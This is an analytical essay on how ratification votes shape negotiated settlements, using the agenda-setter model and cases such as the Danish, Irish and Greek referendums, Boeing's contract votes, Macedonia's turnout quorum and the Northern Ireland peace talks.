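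The model also implies that requiring approval for more of the budget can leave voters worse off. If the setter may spend 45 without a vote, voters will approve at most 55, which is close to what the median voter wants. If voters must approve every pound, the fallback is 0 and the setter can get 100. Romer and Rosenthal made a similar point about "zero-base budgeting", a proposal to make American federal programmes justify their whole budgets every few years. They thought it might strengthen the agencies, because Congress would not want popular programmes to lose all their money.

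Whoever controls the fallback can therefore influence the result without changing the settlement. A proposer who wants more than the voters do gains by making the fallback worse, while making it tolerable protects the voters. For example, if a No to an AI specification left the developer free to deploy its system on its own terms, voters might approve quite a weak specification.

Oregon's school districts offered a way to test the model. They could spend up to a legal limit without a vote, and the limit depended on what the district had spent in 1916. Districts that had spent little that year often had a fallback of zero, for reasons unrelated to the current school board. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that these districts would now spend more than others, all else being equal.

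A later change in Oregon law allowed a more direct comparison. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in cash terms if voters rejected a new budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited school boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Other things may have changed in Oregon during those years, but the result is what the formula predicts when q rises.

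Unlike a school budget, a negotiated settlement has several authors, who may want different things. With v at 50 and q at 20, anything from 20 to 80 can pass, and bargaining determines where in that range the text falls. If one negotiator wants 90 and the other wants 10, they may well end up near the middle. If everyone at the table wants more than the median voter does, they have the same interest as a single agenda setter. So even when voters can reject a settlement, how much they get out of it depends partly on who negotiated it.

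A good fallback also protects voters less if the proposer can call one vote after another. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) model a proposer who can keep making proposals, each designed to beat the policy left by earlier votes. They find that the proposer always gets her favourite outcome, whatever the original fallback, even though voters foresee what she will do. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds when policies can vary in many ways, as when a group divides something among its members.

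### Voting on a bundle

A school budget is a single number, but most settlements contain many clauses, which voters must accept or reject together. Voters can approve a package even if they would reject each clause on its own. Suppose three districts of equal size vote on rules for the AI controller of an electricity grid. One clause gives the North priority when power is short, and another gives the East priority. The numbers below are each district's gains and losses.

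| | North | East | South | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for the North | +3 | −1 | −1 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| Priority for the East | −1 | +3 | −1 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| Both clauses together | +2 | +2 | −2 | Passes, 2 to 1 |

This kind of trade is one of the main benefits of bargaining, as it was for Bill and Jack in Nash's example. Here the three districts gain 2 between them. But if the South lost 4 from each clause instead of 1, it would lose 8 from the package and the three districts together would lose 4, yet the package would still pass by two to one. Since the vote would be the same in both cases, nobody could tell from the result whether the negotiators had found a good trade or had imposed a loss on the South larger than the other districts' gains.

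Bundling can also defeat a package whose clauses are all popular. Suppose a settlement has four controversial clauses, each unacceptable to a different 15 per cent of voters. Each clause would win 85 per cent in a separate vote, but the whole settlement would fail with 60 per cent against it.

For *The puzzle of double referendums in the European Union* (Atikcan 2015), 38 campaigners described how they had fought referendums on European treaties in Denmark and Ireland. Lucinda Creighton, an Irish member of parliament on the Yes side, said that "people needed only one good reason to vote against". Naoise Nunn, of the opposing group Libertas, compared his campaign to guerrilla warfare. He said he would pick one small issue that was open to some doubt, and the Yes side would lose ground as soon as it started explaining.

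A referendum campaign can raise issues that aren't in the settlement's text. Irish opponents of the Lisbon Treaty, which reformed the EU's institutions, warned that it would change the country's abortion laws, and Danes heard that the Maastricht Treaty would bring foreign police onto their streets. Supporters complained that neither treaty had anything to do with these subjects.

Negotiators can't always drop the clause that voters dislike, because another party may have agreed to the rest only for its sake.

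### When voters expect a second offer

In many real votes, nobody knows what will follow a No, although the discussion so far has assumed that voters do. The parties may give up, or they may negotiate a better settlement. Humphreys's patient ratifier could hold out because he knew what the next offer would be, whereas these voters have to guess.

Suppose a deal is worth 60 to a voter, a better deal would be worth 80, and no deal is worth 0. If she is sure a No would be final, she votes Yes. If she thinks a No would lead to the better deal with probability p and otherwise to no deal, then voting No is worth 80p to her, and she should do so if p is above 75 per cent. If she believes the worst result of a No is another vote on the same offer, she has little to lose by rejecting it.

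The expected second offer can replace the fallback in Romer and Rosenthal's formula. With a fallback of 0, a median voter whose ideal is 50 would accept anything up to 100 in a single vote. If she expects the setter to respond to a No by proposing 30, she compares the first proposal with 30 and accepts at most 70.

*The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2022) shows that the chance to make a second offer can help a proposer who is unsure what voters want. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the median voter's ideal is 50 and a 60 per cent chance that it is 15. With a single vote, the proposer's best choice is to ask for 100, which passes 40 per cent of the time and so yields 40 on average. With two votes, the proposer can ask for 70 first. If the voter's ideal is 50, she accepts, because the next proposal would be 30, which is as far below her ideal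 as 70 is above it. If her ideal is 15, she rejects 70 and then accepts 30. The proposer now gets 46 on average.

New York's school districts can hold a second vote on a revised budget if voters reject the first. Evdokimov reports that about 750 districts vote on a budget each year, and that from 2015 to 2019 voters rejected between 0.7 and 2.4 per cent of first proposals and between 16.7 and 33.3 per cent of revised ones. After a second defeat, a district may not spend more than it did the year before. Evdokimov's model suggests that New York should have larger school budgets than New Jersey, which allows no second vote, but he does not test this prediction.

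### The Greek referendum of 2015

The best evidence that expectations matter comes from Greece. In June 2015, the country was running out of money, and its creditors offered further loans in return for austerity, presenting the offer as final. Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras rejected the terms, called a referendum on them with one week's notice and recommended a No.

Both sides campaigned on what would happen next. The opposition parties and several European leaders said that a No would force Greece out of the euro. Tsipras said that a No would strengthen his position in new talks and that the rest of the eurozone would not risk letting Greece leave. On 5 July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the offer.

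For *Noncooperation by Popular Vote*, Walter, Dinas and colleagues surveyed 989 people by telephone the day before the vote. About 58 per cent expected the government to continue negotiating if No won, 27 per cent expected Greece to leave the euro, and the rest didn't know. Three quarters wanted to keep the euro, including 61 per cent of those who intended to vote No.

People who expected Greece to leave the euro were much more likely to vote Yes. They might have differed from other voters in other ways too, so Walter and colleagues matched them with people who had a different expectation but were otherwise very similar, for example in their party and their opinion of the euro. Those who expected an exit were still 30 to 32 percentage points less likely to vote No.

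Expectations about what would follow a No made the most difference among people who wanted to keep the euro, as the theory implies. In this group, those who expected new talks were 38 points more likely to vote No than those with no clear expectation, while those who expected an exit were 23 points less likely. Expectations made much less difference among people who wanted to leave the euro, since they had no reason to fear an exit.

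Matching cannot show whether the expectation or the decision came first. Someone who had already decided to vote No out of anger or loyalty to Tsipras might have found it comforting to believe that new talks would follow. Walter and colleagues checked how strong an unmeasured difference between the two groups would have to be to explain the whole result, and they thought a difference that strong was unlikely. Some of the 30 points may still be rationalisation.

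The bank closure during the campaign gives some separate evidence. The day after Tsipras called the vote, the eurozone's finance ministers refused to extend the existing loan programme and the European Central Bank refused to increase its emergency lending to Greek banks, so the Greek government had to close them. In 33 polls taken over the week, support for Yes was about ten points higher after the closure than before it. In the survey, 12 per cent of voters said the closure had moved them to Yes, and 4 per cent said it had moved them to No.

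Walter and colleagues interpret this as the effect of a costly signal. The creditors' actions were more credible than a mere threat to refuse new talks because they would also cost the creditors money. A month before the referendum, estimates of the next loan package ranged from €30 billion to €50 billion. By the time the two sides agreed on 12 July, the package had reached about €90 billion.

Each side turned out to be half right. Greece kept the euro and the talks continued, as Tsipras had said they would, but the agreement did not give voters better terms. The survey's researchers, writing for the LSE soon afterwards, called it "admittedly harsh". Many people had correctly expected a second offer and voted No hoping it would be better.

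### Second votes in Denmark and Ireland

European treaties need the approval of every member state, so a No in one country can stop a treaty for all of them. On three occasions, voters in a small country rejected a treaty, their government obtained concessions, and a second referendum approved it. Atikcan gives the results:

| Treaty | First vote | Concessions | Second vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht, Denmark | June 1992: 50.7% No, turnout 83.1% | Exemptions from four policies | May 1993: 56.7% Yes, turnout 86.5% |
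| Nice, Ireland | June 2001: 53.9% No, turnout 34.8% | Declaration on military neutrality | October 2002: 62.9% Yes, turnout 49.5% |
| Lisbon, Ireland | June 2008: 53.4% No, turnout 53.1% | Guarantees on neutrality, tax, abortion, workers' rights and Ireland's EU commissioner | October 2009: 67.1% Yes, turnout 59% |

The Danish government invented the method. In December 1992, at a summit in Edinburgh, the other member states agreed that Denmark could stay out of the single currency, common defence, EU citizenship and parts of justice policy. They did not change the treaty itself, so countries that had ratified it did not have to do so again. Opponents in Denmark campaigned on the slogan "Not a comma is moved".

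Supporters also changed what they said about the fallback. In 1992, the No side told Danes that they could reject the treaty and remain members of the European Community as before. In 1993, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, who had been foreign minister during the first vote, argued that a second No would mean leaving. This argument was effective. In a survey that Atikcan cites, half of those who voted No in 1992 said they would have voted Yes if they had expected a break with the Community.

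The effect of the exemptions is hard to separate from the effect of the warning. Of those who had voted No in 1992, 24 per cent thought the second referendum was about something new, and 40 per cent of that group switched to Yes. These switchers were nearly a tenth of the original No voters, or about 5 per cent of everyone who voted, more than enough to reverse such a close result. But the share of voters who feared exclusion also rose, from 14 to 21 per cent, and the Socialist People's Party, one of Denmark's largest opposition groups, changed sides between the two votes.

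Irish politicians learned from the Danes and invited some over to advise them. In 2008, opponents of the Lisbon Treaty used the slogan "Ireland Can Do Better" and told voters that a No would bring a better deal, as it had after the Nice referendum. Those earlier concessions had made another rejection look safer.

In 2009 the same argument worked against the No campaign. John McGuirk of Libertas said that his side had asked for a better deal and now there was one, so "They took the negotiating table away". The financial crisis had also hit Ireland since the first vote, and the Yes campaign offered a choice of "Ruin versus Recovery". A quarter of those who had voted No in 2008 switched to Yes. In a statistical analysis that Atikcan reports, voters who knew about the guarantees on tax and the commissioner were more likely to vote Yes, but so were those who thought a Yes would help the economy.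 The two main factors for those who switched were the economy and a favourable opinion of EU membership.

### Two rejections at Boeing

Boeing's machinists had a simpler way to find out whether they could get a better deal. In September 2024, their union's leaders reached a tentative agreement with the company to raise pay by 25 per cent over four years. According to Fortune (2024), 94.6 per cent of those who voted rejected it. In the same ballot, 96 per cent supported a strike, above the two thirds required, so the members chose the fallback as well as rejecting the offer.

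Boeing's new chief executive had warned union members that a strike would endanger the company's recovery. After the vote, Boeing accepted that its deal with the union's leaders was "not acceptable to the members" and said it was ready to return to the talks (Michigan Public, 2024).

The next offer raised pay by 35 per cent. Zahn, Moore and Ali (2024), in *Boeing strike to continue after workers reject new contract*, report that 64 per cent of voters rejected it too. A main reason, according to Flying's *Machinists Reject Latest Boeing Offer*, was that Boeing would not restore the pension plan workers had lost in 2014. The offer was better in most other respects, with a ratification bonus and larger retirement contributions. The machinists then approved a third offer.

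The first No clearly brought the machinists more money. Support for rejecting the offer fell by 30 points when the offer improved, as one would expect if members were comparing each contract with what they could still hope to get. The votes do not show whether the gains were worth the weeks on strike, and nobody knows what Boeing would have offered if the union's leaders had held out for more from the start.

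### Why some rejections win better terms

A rejection seems to bring better terms when the other side needs the voters' approval and can openly give way without much harm to itself. Boeing could not build its best-selling planes without the machinists. The Maastricht Treaty could not take effect without Denmark, and exempting one small country was a fairly minor concession for the other governments. In Greece, the creditors also had a lot to lose, but they worried that concessions would encourage other indebted countries to hold referendums. Walter and colleagues describe this as a general dilemma for governments responding to a No vote in another country.

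The size of the country matters too. A Danish member of parliament told Atikcan that "when a small country votes No, the small country has a problem," but that when a big one does, the EU has the problem. France and the Netherlands rejected the EU's constitutional treaty in 2005, and neither had to vote on it again. The governments abandoned it, although much of its content returned in the Lisbon Treaty.

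Sometimes voters know that a better offer exists. In 2010, Iceland held a referendum on a plan to repay Britain and the Netherlands for deposits lost in a failed Icelandic bank. By then, according to the LSE (2021), the two countries had offered more favourable terms because they feared a No. Just over 93 per cent of voters rejected the old plan. Voters also rejected the improved plan in 2011, and the dispute went to a court, which ruled in Iceland's favour.

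Other rejections have led to a revised text without a second referendum, as in Colombia, or to no settlement at all, as in Cyprus. Voters can therefore find a precedent for almost any prediction about what follows a No.

### Responsiveness and pressure

A second vote can mean that negotiators have listened to the voters, or that they intend to keep asking until they get the answer they want. The agenda-setter model helps distinguish the two. Suppose the median voter's ideal is 50, she believes the fallback is 45, and the negotiators propose 60. She votes No because she will accept at most 55. The negotiators can win a second vote by lowering the proposal to 55, which is closer to what she wants. They can also keep the proposal at 60 and convince her that the fallback is 40. Both methods produce a Yes, and the Danish and Irish governments used both at once.

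Changing voters' minds about the fallback isn't necessarily unfair. If the fallback really was 40 all along, the first vote rested on a mistake, and correcting it helps voters decide. Adrian Langan, who managed a Yes campaign in the second Nice referendum, admitted there had been "an element of threat, but the threat was real". The case is different when the people making the threat can choose whether to carry it out. Rejecting a treaty does not force a country to leave the EU, and the other governments would have had to decide how to treat Denmark or Ireland after a second No.

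The Carnegie Endowment (2015) regards the concessions as mainly symbolic, which seems too harsh on the Danish exemptions. They let Danes accept most of the treaty in 1993 and decide on the rest later. According to UCD's *Why Denmark is voting on its defence relationship with the EU*, Danish politicians agreed that the country would need a referendum before joining in any of the four exempted policies. In 2000, voters rejected the euro even though most of the political establishment supported it, and the defence exemption lasted until voters ended it in 2022. Carnegie's description better fits several of the Irish guarantees, which mostly assured voters that the treaty would not do things its supporters said it was never going to do.

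The conduct of the second campaign also matters. Before the second Nice referendum, the Irish government stopped the independent Referendum Commission from presenting the arguments for and against the treaty, a practice that had helped the No side. Between the two Lisbon votes, it closed a national forum that had held public debates on Europe. Neither decision addressed voters' objections, and both made it harder for opponents to be heard.

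Joe Higgins, a socialist member of parliament in Ireland, asked how democratic it was to make people vote "until they deliver the right result for the establishment". A senior EU official took the opposite view, telling Atikcan that if 26 countries say Yes and one says No, it is reasonable to ask that country what went wrong and try to fix it. That is a good case for reopening the talks, but it does not answer Higgins's complaint that only a Yes was ever treated as final. When France narrowly approved the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, for example, it was not asked to vote again.

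Rose, in *Voting once or voting twice*, argues that when people vote on a principle before they know the terms, such as whether to leave an organisation, they should have a second referendum once a detailed plan exists. This argument applies less easily to a settlement, because voters have the full text the first time. The case for asking them again has to rest on a change in the text or in the circumstances.

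It also helps if voters can reject a second offer without the proposer ignoring the result. After Boeing's machinists rejected an improved offer, the company made a third. Iceland's voters also rejected an improved offer, and their dispute went to court.

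## Who ratifies, when, and by what majority

Greece, Denmark and Ireland each put a text to a single national electorate, and a simple majority of votes cast decided the result. Alternatively, a legislature can decide, or several groups can each vote separately. The law can require a larger majority or a minimum turnout, and leaders can hold the vote before they have a text. These choices affect which settlements can pass and who can block them.

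### A legislature or an electorate

Canada tried both within a few years. Quebec's premier had refused to sign the country's new constitution in 1981, although it still bound the province, and Prime Minister Brian Mulroney wanted to end the impasse. His first attempt, the Meech Lake Accord, needed the approval of every provincial legislature and lapsed in 1990 without it.

The second attempt was the Charlottetown Accord of August 1992. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Charlottetown Accord (Plain-Language Summary)*, the federal government and all ten provinces approved it. This time the governments asked voters before going to the legislatures. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Charlottetown Accord* (2019) describes the referendum as advisory, held to determine whether to proceed with ratification by the legislatures.

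On 26 October 1992, Quebec voted on the Charlottetown Accord in a referendum under its own law, and the rest of Canada voted on the same question in a separate referendum. The government page *Question and results of the 1992 referendums* gives the No vote as 56.7 per cent in Quebec and 54.3 per cent elsewhere. The accord was not adopted. Electoral Geography's *Canada. Charlottetown Accord Referendum, 1992* lists Yes majorities in only four of the ten provinces, including Ontario, where Yes led by about 12,000 votes out of 4.8 million. Voters in the other six rejected an agreement that their own provincial governments had approved.

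The two accords are not a fair test of whether voters are harder to satisfy than legislatures. Meech Lake failed under a rule that let any one province stop it. Charlottetown would have failed under almost any rule, and it gave voters many things to object to, including a social charter, provincial control of forestry and mining, and a clause on Canada's founding values that recognised Quebec as a distinct society.

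Even so, one reason to ask voters is that opponents of a decision may be more willing to obey it. *Pax Populi?* (Germann 2022) cites survey experiments in Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States in which people were more willing to obey a decision they opposed if it came from a referendum than if representatives, experts or judges had made it.

Holding a ratification vote also means deciding who can take part. In 1988, the whole of France voted on an agreement about New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. Collin, a political scientist who studies referendums in peace processes, says the vote was national to avoid a rejection in New Caledonia itself. In 1973, the British government asked voters in Northern Ireland whether to stay in the United Kingdom. Irish nationalists wanted the whole island to vote and boycotted the poll, so 99 per cent of those who took part chose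 the union. Germann concludes that the vote deepened the grievances it was supposed to settle.

### Separate approval by each group

Under a rule of concurrent majorities, a settlement passes only if each of several groups approves it separately. The risk of failure grows quickly with the number of groups. If each group independently has a 0.8 probability of approving, the probability that all n approve is 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.33 for five groups and 0.11 for ten. For ten groups to have a 0.8 probability of all approving, each would need a probability of nearly 0.98.

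Real groups seldom decide independently, because the same recession or unpopular prime minister affects them all. Suppose that half the time a common mood decides the matter, so that either every group approves, with probability 0.8, or every group rejects. The other half of the time they decide independently. The correlation between any two groups is then 0.5, and the probability that all approve is

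0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ

| Number of groups | All approve, independent | All approve, correlation 0.5 | All approve, perfect correlation | More than half approve, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Groups' votes can also be negatively correlated, since a clause that pleases one group may be what another objects to. Suppose exactly one of five groups rejects the text in any given vote, and each group is equally likely to be the one. Each group then approves 80 per cent of the time, but a settlement that needs all five never passes. Campaigns can also move groups' votes in opposite directions. Loizides (2014), in *Negotiated settlements and peace referendums*, notes that when hostile communities vote at the same time, politicians on each side tend to present the deal as a victory for their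 own people, which weakens the moderates on the other side.

These figures are for a fixed text, but negotiators who know they need all five groups will try to write one that each is likely to accept. They may find that no such text exists.

In return, a minority gets protection from a deal made at its expense. In the earlier example of three districts voting on an electricity grid, the South could have stopped the package if every district had to approve it. The North and the East, which gained 2 each while the South lost 2, could then have won its support by giving it a little more than 1 each, leaving all three better off. In the harsher version, the South lost 8 and the others had only 4 between them to offer, so the rule would rightly have blocked that package for good.

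The same veto lets a group hold out for more than compensation, and it protects only groups that the rule recognises. McEvoy's *Letting 'the People(s)' Decide* distinguishes two ways of recognising them. Voters can register as members of a named community, which may harden the division and leaves out people who belong to neither side. Or the rule can name no groups and rely on regions or a high overall threshold. Switzerland requires a national majority and a majority in more than half of its cantons. Requiring approval from most groups is far less risky than requiring it from all of them, as the last column of the table shows, but it lets the rest be outvoted.

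How much a high threshold protects a minority depends on the minority's size. If the larger community makes up 60 per cent of the voters and they all vote Yes, a two-thirds rule requires only one in six of the others to vote Yes. When Latvia sought to leave the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev insisted on a two-thirds majority. According to Qvortrup's *Independence Referendums* (2018), Russians made up 34 per cent of the population. With equal turnout, they could have blocked independence even if everyone else had voted for it.

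Iraq used regions to protect minorities when it voted on a new constitution in 2005. The constitution needed a national majority and would fail if two thirds of the voters in any three governorates, or provinces, rejected it. Kurdish leaders had wanted an explicit veto for Kurdistan, while a senior Sunni Arab politician had proposed a simple national majority. The compromise gave the Kurds a veto in practice, because three governorates lay within their region. Sunni Arabs also dominated at least three governorates.

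Iraqi voters approved the constitution with 79 per cent in favour, although Sunni Arabs overwhelmingly opposed it. They fell short of two thirds in one of the governorates they needed to block it. McEvoy writes that the constitution had little legitimacy for them and that the referendum appeared to fuel the conflict. Under true concurrent majorities, a simple majority of Sunni Arabs could have stopped the constitution. That might have forced the other parties to negotiate with them or left Iraq without one.

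### Supermajorities

Qvortrup's cases show that a few percentage points can decide a referendum. In 2006, Montenegro needed 55 per cent of the votes cast to leave its union with Serbia, and it got 55.5. On the Caribbean island of Nevis, 62 per cent voted in 1998 to leave the federation with St Kitts, short of the two thirds required. Support for independence there seems to have faded afterwards.

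Majority support lasted in Palau, a group of islands in the Pacific. The constitution required 75 per cent, so five referendums between 1984 and 1990 failed even though more than 60 per cent voted Yes in each. Palau then changed the rule to a simple majority, and a similar vote in 1993 brought independence. The supermajority rule may have saved Nevis from acting on a passing enthusiasm, but it made a lasting majority in Palau wait for years. The first result in each place was not enough to tell whether support would last.

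In 1995, Quebec came within about one percentage point of a majority for secession. Canada's Parliament later passed the Clarity Act, which calls for a "clear majority" in any future vote but does not specify a percentage. The House of Commons is to judge the size of the majority and the turnout after the vote. This allows for unusual circumstances, but it also lets one party to the dispute interpret a result it has already seen.

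### Winning by staying at home

A turnout quorum makes a referendum valid only if enough people take part, usually half of those registered. It is meant to stop a small, well-organised group from deciding the matter when most people don't vote, but it also gives opponents a reason to abstain.

Suppose a settlement needs a majority of votes cast and a turnout of at least 50 per cent. Of 100 registered voters, 45 support it, 20 oppose it and 35 never vote. If the opponents vote, turnout is 65 per cent and the settlement passes by 45 to 20. If they stay at home, turnout falls to 45 per cent and it fails. Whenever fewer than half of all registered voters support a settlement, its opponents can defeat it with a boycott, because people who are too ill, busy or indifferent to vote also keep turnout down.

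Opponents used this tactic in Macedonia. A dispute over the country's name, mainly with Greece, had held up its entry into NATO and the European Union. In June 2018, the two governments agreed to rename the country the Republic of North Macedonia. Parliament called a consultative referendum for 30 September. The question asked voters whether they favoured EU and NATO membership by accepting the agreement with Greece, and did not mention the new name.

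Macedonian law required a majority of registered voters to take part, but OSCE's *The Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia, Referendum, 30 September 2018* (2019) reports that the law did not make clear whether this applied to a consultative vote. President Gjorge Ivanov urged people to boycott the referendum, and nobody organised an active campaign for a No. Euronews' *Low voter turnout clouds overwhelming 'Yes' vote in Macedonian referendum* (2018) put support at 91.4 per cent and turnout at 36 per cent, with nearly all polling stations counted.

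The electoral roll contained 1,806,336 names, according to OSCE's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions*, so more than 903,000 people had to vote, but about 666,000 did. The China-CEE Institute's *Weekly Briefing, Vol. 11, No. 1 (MK), October 2018* (2018) reports that supporters blamed the roll, which listed far more voters than lived in the country. The complaint was fair, but turnout would have reached half only if more than a quarter of the names were wrong.

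The electoral commission ruled that the proposal had not passed, and Ivanov called for the agreement to be annulled. Prime Minister Zoran Zaev went ahead anyway. The name change still needed the votes of two thirds of parliament's 120 members. Only 69 had voted to hold the referendum, so he had to find at least eleven more. Parliament later approved the change, and the country took its new name.

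The Charlottetown referendum was advisory too, but a clear majority against the accord was enough to end it. In Macedonia, both sides could claim to have won, because they had never agreed on whether the quorum applied. Parliament then decided the matter.

Some quorums make boycotts harder. Latvia's requires at least half as many people to vote as in the last parliamentary election, which also reduces the problem of outdated rolls. In 2016, Colombia required a minimum number of Yes votes instead of a minimum turnout. Under that rule, opponents gain no advantage by staying at home rather than voting No. A demanding threshold of this kind would also have defeated Macedonia's proposal, since only about a third of registered voters said Yes, but opponents would have had a reason to vote.

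An ordinary turnout quorum can also defeat a settlement when nobody organises a boycott. Ireland's second vote on the Nice Treaty produced a clear majority for Yes, but turnout would have fallen half a percentage point short of a 50 per cent quorum, making the vote invalid.

### A mandate before there is a text

Loizides argues that leaders in peace talks often wait too long to hold a vote. By the time they have a finished agreement, they may have lost their popularity, and the foreign governments that pressed for a deal may have nothing left to offer. He recommends a mandate referendum, held before or during the talks, in which voters authorise their leaders to seek a settlement.

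His main example is South Africa. By early 1992, President F. W. de Klerk was negotiating an end to apartheid, the system of white minority rule. His National Party then lost a by-election in Potchefstroom, and his opponents said he no longer represented white South Africans. He called a referendum for March, asking whether voters supported continuing the reforms he had begun in 1990, which aimed at a negotiated new constitution. Only white people could vote, which de Klerk justified by saying that they alone were divided over the need for reform.

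F. W. de Klerk promised to resign if he lost South Africa's 1992 referendum. He said beforehand that he would treat a majority as authority to sign binding agreements, and that asking white voters again would be pointless unless the final settlement differed substantially from what his party then envisaged. His party's officials had expected 55 per cent at best, but he won 68.7 per cent.

The early vote had several advantages. It settled who spoke for white South Africans, so the other side could make concessions with less fear that voters would later reject the deal. The African National Congress (ANC), the main movement of the black majority, had no referendum of its own to win and could condemn a whites-only vote in principle while still helping de Klerk. When the opposition Conservative Party said a Yes meant "white suicide", Nelson Mandela reassured white farmers about their land. Loizides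 also thinks a defeat would have done less damage than the rejection of a finished agreement, because a leader who loses a mandate can resign without discrediting the terms of a future settlement.

Schelling's reasoning suggests that a negotiator who already has a mandate loses leverage, because he can no longer say that the voters will reject a bad deal. Loizides nonetheless believes that such a negotiator can demand more in return for the certainty he offers. De Klerk did become more demanding after the referendum, but the ANC also had less reason to help him, since the vote had weakened his right-wing opponents. He obtained protection for property and minority rights, but the final settlement did not include permanent power-sharing.

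Critics accused de Klerk of breaking his promises on power-sharing, and the referendum could not settle the argument. White voters had chosen between continuing the talks and stopping them, without a text to judge, so nobody knows how many would have accepted a constitution without permanent power-sharing. De Klerk's condition for a second vote did little to help, because he would decide whether the settlement differed substantially from his plans. Rose's case for voting twice, first on the principle and then on the detailed plan, fits this situation well, but the second vote would bring back the risk that a mandate is supposed to remove.

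Mandates can also serve leaders who do not want a settlement. Bosnian Serb leaders sought a mandate in 1994 so that they could refuse concessions. In 2004, Ariel Sharon lost an unofficial vote among members of his Likud party on leaving Gaza and ignored the result. Loizides cites this as a sign that losing an informal vote does little harm, but it also suggests that winning one might not bind anyone.

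Loizides relies heavily on a contrast between South Africa and Cyprus, where voters decided on a finished plan. But the two countries differed in many other ways. For instance, many white South Africans expected a No vote to bring violence and sanctions, though de Klerk's advisers told Loizides that fear of sanctions had little effect on their own decisions.

Leaders who want a vote on the finished text can still prepare for it early. *When the People Have the Final Say* (Amaral, 2019) notes that after secret talks, people often have only a month or two to understand a long legal document. Amaral recommends deciding at the start whether to hold a referendum, so that negotiators can explain the likely compromises as they go. She does not suggest negotiating in public, because too much openness would make those compromises harder to reach.

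### Comparing many referendums

Collin (2023), in *Peacemaking Referendums*, classifies referendums by whether they are part of a negotiation and whether they are meant to end the conflict for good. This gives four types, each with its own risks and benefits. The South African vote, for example, was part of a negotiation but could not conclude it, whereas a vote on a final peace agreement is supposed to be part of the negotiation and conclude it.

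Collin developed these types from 13 cases, and a related article draws on 31. It concludes that referendums can help peacemaking when they are well designed and well carried out, but can also lead to mass violence, deeper polarisation or trouble in implementing an agreement. Thirty-one cases are not many to divide among four types. Collin also counts some pairs of votes as one case, such as those in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. Unless we define good design before looking at the results, we may call a referendum well designed because it turned out well.

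Qvortrup has studied referendums on ethnic and national questions over more than two centuries. McEvoy summarises him as finding that they lead to peaceful solutions when the groups agree to hold the vote and the international community accepts the result. Qvortrup contrasts Montenegro in 2006, where the two sides had negotiated first, with Croatia and Bosnia in the early 1990s, where independence votes without such a settlement preceded wars. Collin cautions that most of the referendums in Qvortrup's study took place in peacetime and were not attempts to end a conflict. Wilson (2014), in *Book Review*, thought Qvortrup could have done more to compare the different kinds of vote and what determined their effects.

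It also matters who has agreed to the vote. Indonesia and Portugal, the former colonial power, agreed to the UN-organised vote in East Timor in 1999. On a turnout of 98 per cent, 78 per cent of voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia and chose independence. Indonesian-backed militias then attacked villages that had supported independence. Qvortrup blames the violence on the short preparation and the lack of a credible police force.

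The most systematic test is Germann's study of 106 referendums on autonomy or independence between 1946 and 2012. Of these, 45 were agreed, meaning that representatives of both the majority and the minority had publicly supported the vote and its terms, and the other 61 were unilateral. Germann compared each dispute with itself at other times, which removes the influence of lasting features such as geography or old hatreds. The risk of a new separatist war was about two percentage points lower in the year of an agreed vote and the year after, but about eleven points higher after a unilateral vote.

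Ongoing wars were also more likely to end after a vote that both sides had agreed to hold, but only six such votes took place during a war. Germann's cases are votes on self-rule, and the two sides could agree to hold one without first negotiating a settlement for voters to approve.

The larger difficulty in all these studies is that governments choose when to hold referendums. They are more likely to agree on one when they are already willing to compromise, and leaders prefer votes they expect to win. De Klerk's party even used recent opinion polls to word the question. Peace after an agreed referendum may therefore result more from the conditions that made agreement possible than from the vote. Germann accepts that agreed votes mostly occur where the risk of violence is already fairly low, and that his statistics cannot fully solve the problem.

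He also ran a survey experiment, which avoids that problem by varying the agreement. He asked people in Scotland and England about a hypothetical second referendum on Scottish independence, held with or without the British government's consent. Consent made little difference to the Scots, who tended to think the vote fair either way. With consent, English people thought the vote much fairer and were much more willing to accept a Scottish decision to leave.

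## Northern Ireland in 1998 and Cyprus in 2004

In May 1998, voters in Northern Ireland approved a peace agreement that elected parties had negotiated over almost two years. In April 2004, Greek Cypriots rejected a plan to reunite Cyprus that the United Nations had finished writing less than four weeks earlier. Turkish Cypriots, voting separately on the same day, approved it. Amaral (2016), in *Negotiations with Peace Settlement Referendums*, argues that the way negotiators produced each text helps explain how people voted on it. If she is right, anyone planning a ratification vote has to run the talks with that vote in mind from the start, because choosing a good threshold and date is not enough.

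### Who negotiated in Northern Ireland

Most Protestants in Northern Ireland were unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and most Catholics were nationalists, who favoured a united Ireland. Armed groups from both communities had been fighting since around 1970. In 1974, moderates from both sides formed a joint government, but a general strike by loyalists, the more militant unionists, brought it down after five months. The British and Irish governments eventually concluded that a deal would not last unless the parties linked to the armed groups helped negotiate it.

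An election on 30 May 1996 decided who would negotiate. Each of the 18 constituencies elected five delegates from party lists, and the ten parties with the most votes received two extra delegates each. Amaral says the British government designed this system to get the small loyalist parties into the talks. Two of those parties and the Northern Ireland Women's Coalition got in with only their two extra delegates. Catholic and Protestant women had founded the Coalition that year because the system gave small parties a chance.

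The Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) had the most delegates, with 30 of the 110, followed by the harder-line Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), with 24. The main nationalist parties were the moderate Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), with 21, and Sinn Féin, with 17.

To join the talks, a party had to win seats and commit itself to exclusively peaceful methods, under the ground rules of March 1996 (kept in the online archive CAIN). The Irish Republican Army (IRA) had ended its ceasefire that February, so the governments kept out Sinn Féin, the party linked to it. The IRA restored the ceasefire in 1997 and Sinn Féin joined the talks, but the DUP and the small UK Unionist Party then walked out. The ten parties that won seats were never all in the talks at the same time.

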